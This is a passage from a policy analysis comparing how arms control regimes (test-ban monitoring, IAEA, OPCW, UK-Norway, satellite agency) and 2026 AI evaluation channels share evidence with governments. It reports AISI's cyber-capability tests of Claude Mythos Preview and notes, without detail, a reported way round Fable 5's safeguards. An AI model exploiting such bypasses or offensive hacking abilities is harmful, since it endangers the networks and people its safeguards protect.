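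Estimates of the yield depend heavily on whether there was a cavity. Rombach multiplies the State Department's figure of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40, the usual range for decoupling in rock, and gets 200 to 400 tonnes. Rombach thinks a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the experiments the treaty permits are less powerful. But this assumes the cavity that the United States alleges. Without one, the signal fits an explosion of about 10 tonnes, and Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, thought that a few tonnes of chemical explosive could have produced it (Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026)). Rombach accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

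Ivan Kitov, a seismologist who has published on the IDC's methods, made the most thorough use of the raw recordings. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of the network's data for signals that resembled those from earlier events in the region. His method compares the waveform of a known event with each stretch of the recording, and it can find signals about ten times weaker than the IDC's usual software can, which detects sudden changes in the noise.

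Kitov used templates from 76 past events to find 30 events in a wide area around Lop Nur between 21 and 23 June 2020, including 12 on the 22nd. The IDC's Reviewed Event Bulletin listed only one in the same area and period, a magnitude 3.9 event at 10:38 UTC on 22 June, which Kitov considered too strong to be the alleged test. The bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4 in this region, so the absence of a magnitude 2.75 event from it is little evidence that none occurred. A government that received the bulletin without the recordings could not have known how many events were missing.

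Kitov's search did not settle the accusation. The time of the alleged test was unclear when Kitov wrote the paper, so the paper does not single out the signals at 09:18. Most of the 30 events occurred at times of day that suggested open-pit mining and other industry. An automatic search found the events, and an analyst would still have to review them.

Other public sources added little. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared satellite images of a tunnel at Lop Nur and found nothing that supported or disproved the allegation. They also searched several geological databases, which showed no seismic event at the site that day but did include an earthquake about 200 km away, in the same minute as the one in the IDC's bulletin. Anyone relying on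 the databases would have missed the signals at the centre of the dispute, which the monitoring network had recorded.

### Stations depend on their hosts

A country that hosts a monitoring station can stop the station's data from reaching the test-ban organization in Vienna. In April 2020 the US State Department accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" from its stations, in a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *What's Behind US Concerns About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing* (2020). The department listed this among its reasons for doubting that China was keeping to the test ban.

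A CTBTO spokeswoman gave a less suspicious explanation. She said data from all the certified Chinese stations had stopped in 2018, after the CTBTO finished testing and certifying them, while the two sides negotiated contracts for running them. Transmission from all five stations resumed in August 2019 and had been virtually uninterrupted since that September (Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*). A later State Department report repeated some of the concerns about Lop Nur but left out the claim about the stations (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*).

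On this account, the Chinese stations had resumed sending data about ten months before the alleged test, so the interruption is not evidence that China was hiding that event. It does show that a contract dispute can stop a country's stations from sending data for months. China had also been slow to connect its stations. It signed the treaty in 1996, but the stations began sending data only after the head of the CTBTO visited in August 2013, according to the CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data*.

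In August 2019, an explosion at Russia's Nyonoksa naval test range killed several people and released radioactive material. Two days later, the two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting, and two more Russian stations stopped on 13 August. The outages raised suspicion. The Russian operators reported a technical failure, and the data later resumed, but other governments could not tell whether the explanation was true. They had also lost measurements that might have shown what had exploded.

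Stations in neighbouring countries offer some protection, since China could not have switched off the one in Kazakhstan. But a station 700 km away records a magnitude 2.75 event poorly. Yeaw said in Geneva that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows to its Nevada test site. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that seismologists in China surely have better recordings, from a large national earthquake network that is mostly closed to foreigners.

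### What other governments were left with

An inspection might have settled the matter. Inspectors can measure small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, which may reveal an underground cavity or damaged rock. But no state can demand an inspection until the treaty is in force, and the United States made its accusation more than five years after the alleged test. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) concluded that the delay and the lack of inspections make it hard to resolve the dispute objectively in favour of either side.

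Most of the public analysis came from well-equipped institutions in rich countries, or from specialists such as Kitov, though national centres elsewhere may have advised their governments in private. An analyst who had just finished the course in Vienna could have downloaded the Makanchi recording, found the signal and seen how weak it was. A foreign ministry under pressure from Washington or Beijing could then have declined to endorse either version and given its own reasons. Further analysis would have taken skills like those of Kitov or NORSAR, and even they did not reach a verdict.

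Even governments with plenty of seismologists may not make full use of them. In August, six months after the accusation, Rombach was still urging Germany and Europe to draw up an independent assessment of the evidence. Rombach argued that if China failed to respond openly, that would be strong grounds for concluding it had carried out a test. This seems too strong, because China keeps most of its nuclear programme secret and might well refuse to answer even if it had not carried out a test.

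In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China had been privately discussing China's arsenal, amid American doubts about China's compliance with the test ban (cited in Political Wire (2026), *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*). By October the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie (2026), *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*). Such visits could produce better evidence than any distant station. But the treaty's right of access covers only data that reaches the CTBTO, so the other signatories would learn only what the two governments chose to tell them.

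## How do other arms control regimes inform states that cannot check for themselves?

Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, every member receives the evidence and judges it for itself. By contrast, the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, keeps its inspection data confidential and announces its own conclusions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban, sends samples to laboratories in several countries and reports their findings. Britain and Norway have tested a device that gives a yes-or-no answer about a warhead without revealing its design. In 1978 France proposed an agency that would share satellite evidence with states that had no satellites.

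| Arrangement | Who gathers the evidence | Who draws the conclusion | What a state without its own capability receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors, with tips from governments | The IAEA secretariat, though a board of governments rules on violations | Yearly conclusions without the data |
| Chemical weapons | OPCW teams and designated laboratories | The OPCW secretariat, on which chemical it was | A public summary, and sometimes the full report |
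| UK-Norway exercises | The host's staff, under the eyes of foreign inspectors | The inspectors | A red or green light, if it is the inspecting state |
| Proposed satellite agency | The agency, at first using other states' satellites | The agency's analysts on what an image shows, governments on what to do | Images and analysis |

### Nuclear safeguards

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. IAEA inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and use surveillance equipment. To find secret sites, they rely on the limited information they can collect themselves and on whatever national intelligence agencies choose to tell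 them.

The IAEA's agreements with states forbid it to pass what it learns to other governments. It may share specific information with its own staff and its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, but only as far as the work requires. These limits protect commercial and industrial secrets, and without them many governments would hesitate to let foreigners measure the contents of a fuel plant. A government worried about a neighbour's reactor therefore can't see the measurements or redo the analysis.

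A state that cannot check for itself has to rely on the IAEA secretariat's conclusions, so their wording matters. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. For 75 of them, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For another 61, it could say this only about the material they had declared. A reader who overlooked the word "declared" might think the IAEA had ruled out a secret programme in those 61 states too.

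All 136 of these states had accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Another 45 states had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol, so the IAEA could not give them the broader conclusion. By mid-2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, including a few without a full safeguards agreement.

The protocol exists largely because of Iraq, which came close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991 while under IAEA inspection. The inspectors had concentrated on declared sites and missed the secret ones, so every government that relied on their conclusions was also wrong. According to Baker, the strengthened system has had no known major failures, though some may remain undiscovered.

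When the IAEA secretariat has doubts about a state, it reports them to the Board, whose member governments decide whether the state has broken its obligations. The Board asked the Director General for a full assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, and he responded with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach. A Board member with no nuclear experts of its own could base its vote on the assessment instead of choosing between American and Iranian accounts.

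### Chemical weapons and the Salisbury case

The OPCW has its own laboratory, but it sends samples from investigations to outside laboratories that it has tested and approved. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs accreditation to an international quality standard and must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests. It also needs three As, or two As and a B, on its three most recent tests. A laboratory that fails may lose its designation or have it suspended, and either way it stops receiving real samples.

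The OPCW publishes the grades. In March 2026 its list for environmental samples had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were suspended. The only four with a C or D among their recent grades were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so these were probably the suspended ones. Evidently even a well-funded laboratory can fail a test.

China, Iran, Russia and the United States all have laboratories on the list, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole network as a tool of one side. No African country has one. The OPCW announced in July 2024 that it had designated a laboratory in Algeria, but that laboratory is not on the 2026 list for environmental samples. For countries that want to join, the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes an entry-level competency test and a twinning programme, in which paired laboratories exchange staff for training.

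The best-known use of the network came after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned along with his daughter and a police officer in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Britain identified the poison as a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain also asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

An OPCW team took blood from the three victims and collected samples from contaminated places. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), the team sealed the samples and took them to the OPCW's laboratory, where staff divided each one in front of a British expert and gave Britain a share. Two designated laboratories then analysed the environmental samples, and two others analysed the blood. The team also obtained shares of samples that the British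 authorities collected, to check Britain's analysis.

The results came out in two versions on 12 April. The public version, the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), is less than two pages long. In it the OPCW confirmed Britain's findings on the identity of the chemical and added that the chemical was very pure, but did not name it. The classified report for member states gave the name and structure, so a government could ask its own chemists what the substance was and who was known to have worked on it.

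Other governments received the full report only because Britain allowed it. The visit counted as technical assistance to Britain, so under the OPCW's confidentiality rules Britain could have kept the report to itself. The next state to ask for help may be less open, particularly if the findings don't support its account.

Even the full report did not include the laboratories' own reports, and a dispute soon arose over what one of them contained. Two days after the release, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia had confidential information from the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he said that Spiez had found a different chemical agent, BZ, and that BZ had been in Western arsenals but Russia had never developed it.

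The Director-General replied in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the OPCW's laboratory had put a chemical used to make BZ into a control sample, as a routine test of whether the laboratories would find it. Two laboratories had found it, and the full report recorded this. The chemical had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury.

This explanation is convincing because control samples are standard practice, but most governments could not check it. To protect the laboratories from pressure, the OPCW does not give states their reports or reveal which laboratories it used. The Director-General told delegates that they must continue to put their faith in the system. The published grades give governments some basis for that faith, but they show only how well a laboratory usually performs, not what it found in Salisbury.

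The head of the OPCW laboratory briefed delegates on the technical work at the same meeting, but the OPCW's policy was not to answer governments' criticism in public. This disadvantages small states without a delegation at its headquarters in The Hague. The OPCW (2019) described its unclassified yearly summary of inspections as especially valuable to these states, but the 2018 summary came out in September 2019, too late to help with the dispute over Salisbury.

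The OPCW had identified the poison without saying who used it, so governments that wanted to know whether Russia was responsible had to weigh Britain's intelligence against Russia's denial. In June 2018, over Russia's opposition, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria and, if asked, help any member identify who carried out an attack on its territory. A finding about who used a chemical weapon is more useful to a small state than one that only identifies the chemical, but it also gives the accused government more reason to attack the secretariat.

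### The UK-Norway Initiative

Inspectors who measure a nuclear warhead closely enough to be sure it is real could learn how to build one. In 2007, Britain and Norway began working on ways for a state without nuclear weapons to help check that another state is dismantling its nuclear weapons. They described this as the first research of its kind to include a state without nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others acquire these weapons, so Britain could not give Norwegian scientists unrestricted access to a warhead.

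Their main technical project was an information barrier, a device that makes a secret measurement and shows only whether the object passed. The version in Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) checks for weapons-grade plutonium, which contains much more plutonium-239 than plutonium-240. An inspection would work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a minimum ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240.
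2. The host presents a sealed container, and a detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from it. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies.
3. Software in a closed electronic unit calculates the ratio and compares it with the agreed minimum.
4. The unit shows a green light if the ratio is high enough and a red light if it is not.
5. The unit deletes the measurements.

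If the minimum ratio were ten to one, the inspectors would see the same green light for fifteen to one as for thirty to one. They would learn that the plutonium was suitable for a weapon, but not its exact composition, which the host may regard as secret. Researchers have proposed computing methods with a similar purpose for AI.

The inspectors never see the measurements, so they can rely on the light only if they trust the device that controls it. The host has to trust the same device, and would worry that one brought by the inspectors was secretly recording the design. If the host supplied it instead, the inspectors would worry that it showed green whatever was in the container.

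Tolk (2007) explains in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that testing cannot rule out a hidden switch that makes a device work properly in every test and give a false answer in the real inspection. Even the measuring time can leak information, because a short one suggests a strong radioactive source. The host may therefore have to hide how quickly the device's light came on.

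Inspectors can pick devices at random and take them apart in their own laboratory, but only before the devices have measured anything secret, because afterwards the host has good reason to refuse. The British and Norwegian device has replaceable modules to ease this problem. The host can swap any module at the inspectors' request, and the inspectors can then examine the removed module. After a measurement, the module they would most like to see is the one that processed the data, but they could examine only the others.

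Britain and Norway designed the device together, so each knew what every part was for. They tested it on plutonium in 2012, but in 2015 they still called it a research tool and expected difficulties using it in the field. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that nearly thirty years of work in several countries had produced no widely accepted device. They built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only about 4,200 transistors, and its makers are very unlikely to have rigged it for warhead inspections, because nobody had yet thought of using it in one.

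Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, used no digital electronics. Their circuit has about 500 simple parts, large enough for an inspector to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. In tests, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake. They accept that someone could tamper with a part in the factory or during shipping, and they leave checking the detector to later work.

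Britain and Norway also rehearsed whole inspections. In June 2009 they swapped roles, and British inspectors from the invented state of "Luvania" watched Norwegian hosts from "Torland" dismantle a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt. Torland supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements under the inspectors' supervision. The measuring device correctly showed a green light all four times. The two countries' report, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), records that the inspectors were highly confident they had followed the same object from start to finish.

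The inspectors could not confirm that the item had ever been a bomb. A green light would have shown only that the container held the declared material, and a host with spare plutonium could have put some in an empty casing. Britain and Norway called this the initialization problem and had no solution to it.

In a second exercise, in 2010, Norwegians acted as inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the hosts would not give them plans of the building or discuss how the container was made. The Norwegians left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not work out how to deploy the detector to rule out a faked measurement. Governments that receive a yes-or-no answer need to know a good deal about how the other side obtained it.

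As an inspecting state, Norway would have more to rely on than the device's light, because it helped build the device. Other states would have to rely on the inspectors' report, though they can study the published hardware plans and software. Britain and Norway took some steps to involve more states. Twelve other states without nuclear weapons sent people to a workshop in 2011, and students from Egypt and South Africa later took part in practice inspections.

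### France's proposed satellite agency

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles from space, and nearly every other government had to rely on what one of them chose to reveal. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed an alternative at the United Nations on 25 May 1978. In a speech quoted in Dupuy's *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*, he said disarmament should take place "under the control of all and for the benefit of all".

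In a memorandum, the French Government (1978) pointed out that satellites, especially military ones, had already become very precise. France wanted an international satellite monitoring agency so that every country could benefit from them. The agency would first analyse images from other countries' satellites, then build ground stations to receive the data directly, and finally launch its own satellites.

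The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea of an international satellite monitoring agency. Both superpowers were among the 18 states that abstained, according to Dorn (1986) in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*. A group of government experts met in Geneva in 1979 under a French chairman and agreed unanimously on its preliminary conclusions, the United Nations reported that year. The United Nations published the full study as *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency*.

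The experts judged the agency technically feasible. They estimated that even with its own satellites, it would cost well under 1% of the world's yearly military spending. That spending was then roughly $500 billion, so the limit was about $5 billion, which was still a lot for an international organisation. The first stage would have been much cheaper, but it depended on images from the states that already had satellites, and the two with the best satellites did not want the agency.

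The Soviet Union objected to monitoring that was not tied to a particular disarmament agreement, and thought the parties to each agreement should do the checking. The United States doubted that the agency was practical and preferred to rely on its own satellites. Neither had much to gain from an agency that would have let other governments test American and Soviet claims, and that might have photographed things both preferred to keep secret. The agency was never set up, although Freedman and Schear (1986) noted in *International verification arrangements* that the proposal had been popular with almost everyone else.

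Governments can now buy detailed satellite images from private companies, which meets part of the need France identified, but their access is not guaranteed. In March 2025, for example, the US government suspended Ukraine's use of a service that supplied commercial satellite images.

### Leaving judgement to states or to a secretariat

For a government with no experts, a secretariat's conclusion is usually more useful than the raw evidence, because it needs no further analysis and a minister can cite it without appearing to take orders from an ally. But the secretariat may be wrong, as the IAEA was about Iraq before 1991, and governments without the data are unlikely to notice.

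The OPCW's handling of the Salisbury poisoning comes closest to giving states both a conclusion and the evidence for it. The secretariat answered a narrow factual question, and member states received a report detailed enough for their own chemists to examine. This worked because one laboratory can check another's identification of a chemical. Showing that a country has no secret weapons programme is much harder, and in those cases governments without satellites or spies are most likely to depend on governments that have them.

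On 5 February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs and drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological agents. The council members could see the pictures but had no way to question the people behind the claims.

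The United States' main source on Iraq's alleged mobile weapons laboratories was an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had spoken to German intelligence. American intelligence officers had almost no direct contact with him before the war, and he later admitted that he had made the story up. A government that accepted Colin Powell's account of the laboratories was therefore trusting American officials who had themselves relied on German intelligence.

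The IAEA could test some of the other claims because it had inspectors in Iraq and obtained some of the documents. On 7 March its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the council that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. One letter was signed with the name of a minister who had left office about eleven years before the date on the letter. ElBaradei also reported that inspectors had found no evidence in three months that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

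The secretariat was right this time, but its earlier mistake weakened its case. On 16 March US Vice President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently missed what Iraq was doing. Other governments could not see the inspection data, so they had to decide whether the IAEA had improved since 1991 or the Americans knew something it didn't.

Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan were the undecided members of the council, and all came under heavy pressure to support a resolution that would have opened the way to war. The inspectors' reports gave them a reason to withhold support that did not depend on trusting either the United States or Iraq. The United States, Britain and Spain could not find enough votes and abandoned the resolution on 17 March. The invasion began three days later.

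## What AI evaluation results reach other governments, and who can withhold them?

A government that cannot test frontier models can still learn a good deal about them from developers' long reports, the test results that AISI publishes (it publishes only some), and reviews of the evidence by two international groups of scientists. But no treaty gives governments a right to AI evaluation results comparable to their right to test-ban data, and access to these results became less reliable in 2026. The United States cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June. In September it asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had tested them.

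### Six channels

| Channel | Level of access | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' public reports | Up to a full report, which the developer edits | Nobody, but readers cannot check the records |
| AISI's published evaluations | A summary, often with methods | Nobody, but other governments cannot choose what AISI tests |
| Reports to the EU AI Office | A full report, in confidence | Governments outside the EU, and usually national ministries inside it |
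| International AI Safety Report | A summary of published research | Nobody, but it has no confidential results |
| UN scientific panel | A summary of published research | Nobody, but it has no confidential results |
| Paris Call alerts | Probably a short warning | Possibly every state that has not signed |

Developers' own reports are the most detailed public ones. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and published a 244-page report on it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published such a report without putting the model on sale. Governments could therefore read about a model that almost none of them could use. But a developer decides most of what goes into its report, and readers see only the transcripts it selects.

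In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. This is slightly overstated, because AISI designs its own tests, though it needs a developer's consent to run them before release.

Anyone can read AISI's published results, but they go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. At the first rate, capabilities would grow nearly threefold in a year, and at the second, nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. A ministry that planned its security spending around the November estimate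 would have been badly underprepared by spring.

AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. Any government with the chips and staff could run such tests itself, and would learn roughly what the best closed models could do about half a year before the open-weight models were released.

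The EU receives fuller reports in confidence. A developer that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sends a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the EU market. It describes the model, the risks the developer found, the tests it ran and its reasons for going ahead. The developer may black out passages only where its own country's national security laws require it. This exception could matter more if Washington classifies more test results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

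Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily judge how useful they are. Developers publish shortened versions only when this helps assess or reduce the risks. A government in Africa or Latin America has no right to the full reports, and even a ministry in Lisbon does not receive them automatically.

The two scientific reviews are open to every government. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February, before any of the models in this year's dispute. The United Nations has since set up its own panel of 40 scientists, whose first report was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in July. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026), from a London think tank, urged the UN to use that report to build a public picture of AI's risks and capabilities. Neither group tests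 frontier models itself or can make a company hand over results, so both will have less to review if developers and institutes publish less.

The newest channel, the Paris Call, is still mostly a promise. It is a declaration by governments and AI companies that came out of a meeting President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits the signatories in general terms to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". On serious incidents, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They have not settled who would receive an alert or what it would contain.

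Another promise in the declaration may prove more useful to governments that cannot test models. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also want the international network of AI institutes, which already runs joint tests, to help make results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". They set no deadlines. They also did not define "sensitive", so a developer could still withhold any finding by calling it that.

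Official versions of the Paris Call differ in their wording and signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification, and the Dutch version also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories. Of the nine states, Sierra Leone probably has the most to gain, since it is the least able to test frontier models itself.

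*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the call by 10 November, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Anthropic and OpenAI did sign, but their signatures would not help much if the US government asked them to withhold something, as it had done less than two months earlier.

### Mythos Preview in April

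Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model and published its findings about a week after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the 32 steps would take a person 20 hours.

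AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is only weak evidence that industrial sites such as power stations are safe from it.

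This report could have been useful to a security official in Chile. It gave evidence that an AI model could attack a small, poorly protected network by itself once inside, and it recommended basic measures such as regular security updates and strict control of who can log in. But only someone with access to the model could check whether Chile's own hospitals were as vulnerable.

Most European governments were in a similar position. The Decoder reported that Politico had spoken to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The talks had given the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but the agency had not been able to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The European Commission did not answer questions about whether its AI Office had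 access. Meanwhile, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK had already acted on AISI's findings.

The code of practice may not have helped, because its main reporting duty starts when a model goes on the EU market. Laura Caroli, a researcher who worked on the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model there. EU guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, so a lawyer could argue that the duty applied. Still, the AI Office may learn least about the models that a developer considers too dangerous to sell.

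The Decoder attributed Europe's exclusion mainly to a lack of technical capacity. AISI had £100 million in public money and more than 100 technical staff, and it could pay above normal government rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, but rigid pay scales and slow recruitment had made it hard to attract specialists. This explanation implies that other governments could get access by building something like AISI, but that looked much less certain by September.

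### The restrictions of June

The US government was gaining access to models while most European governments were asking for it. In May, the US announced early-access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had new terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

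On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that classifies the government's main cyber tests of AI models. It requires several departments and agencies to develop a secret process for measuring how well the models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention sharing them with any foreign government.

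About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The story relied on several unnamed people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction.

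The halt is better established than the instruction. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported as fact that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It added that the centre had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House.

Many countries use Chinese models because they can download and run them, so CAISI's reports on some of those models had been useful to other governments. In a letter of 30 June, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator pointed out that CAISI had exposed serious security weaknesses in the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Budd supported the administration's security aims and agreed that the NSA should take part in testing, but he still wanted CAISI to publish what it could, mainly for American researchers and companies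 to use.

On 12 June the government went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards for general use. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. As worded, the ban also covered AISI's British staff, although AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

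The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that the method exposed only a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the administration's stated concern was broader, namely that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse the models. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, and the government did not publish the evidence others would need to check the company's account.

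According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away days later. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, which an unnamed source told Reuters numbered more than 100. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government.

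In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that developers would need government approval for their lists of early users. A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. But OpenAI had said in June that it was limiting new models to trusted partners to comply with government requests.

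### The unpublished testing framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing arrangement. On 3 August the White House announced that the design was finished, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the start date for testing (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reported that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, would know the details.

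Protect Democracy, an American non-profit group, went to court to obtain the documents. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the disclosure as "very partly" complete. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

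This secrecy would limit how useful a leaked or shared verdict could be to another government. If a US official told the Brazilian government that a new model had fallen below the threshold for a covered frontier model, the Brazilians would not know how high the threshold was or which kinds of attack the testers had tried.

### US agencies first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist.

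The British government did not publicly criticise Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that a spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the week before. At that stage, Anthropic's decision could have been a one-off. Meanwhile, ENISA had begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

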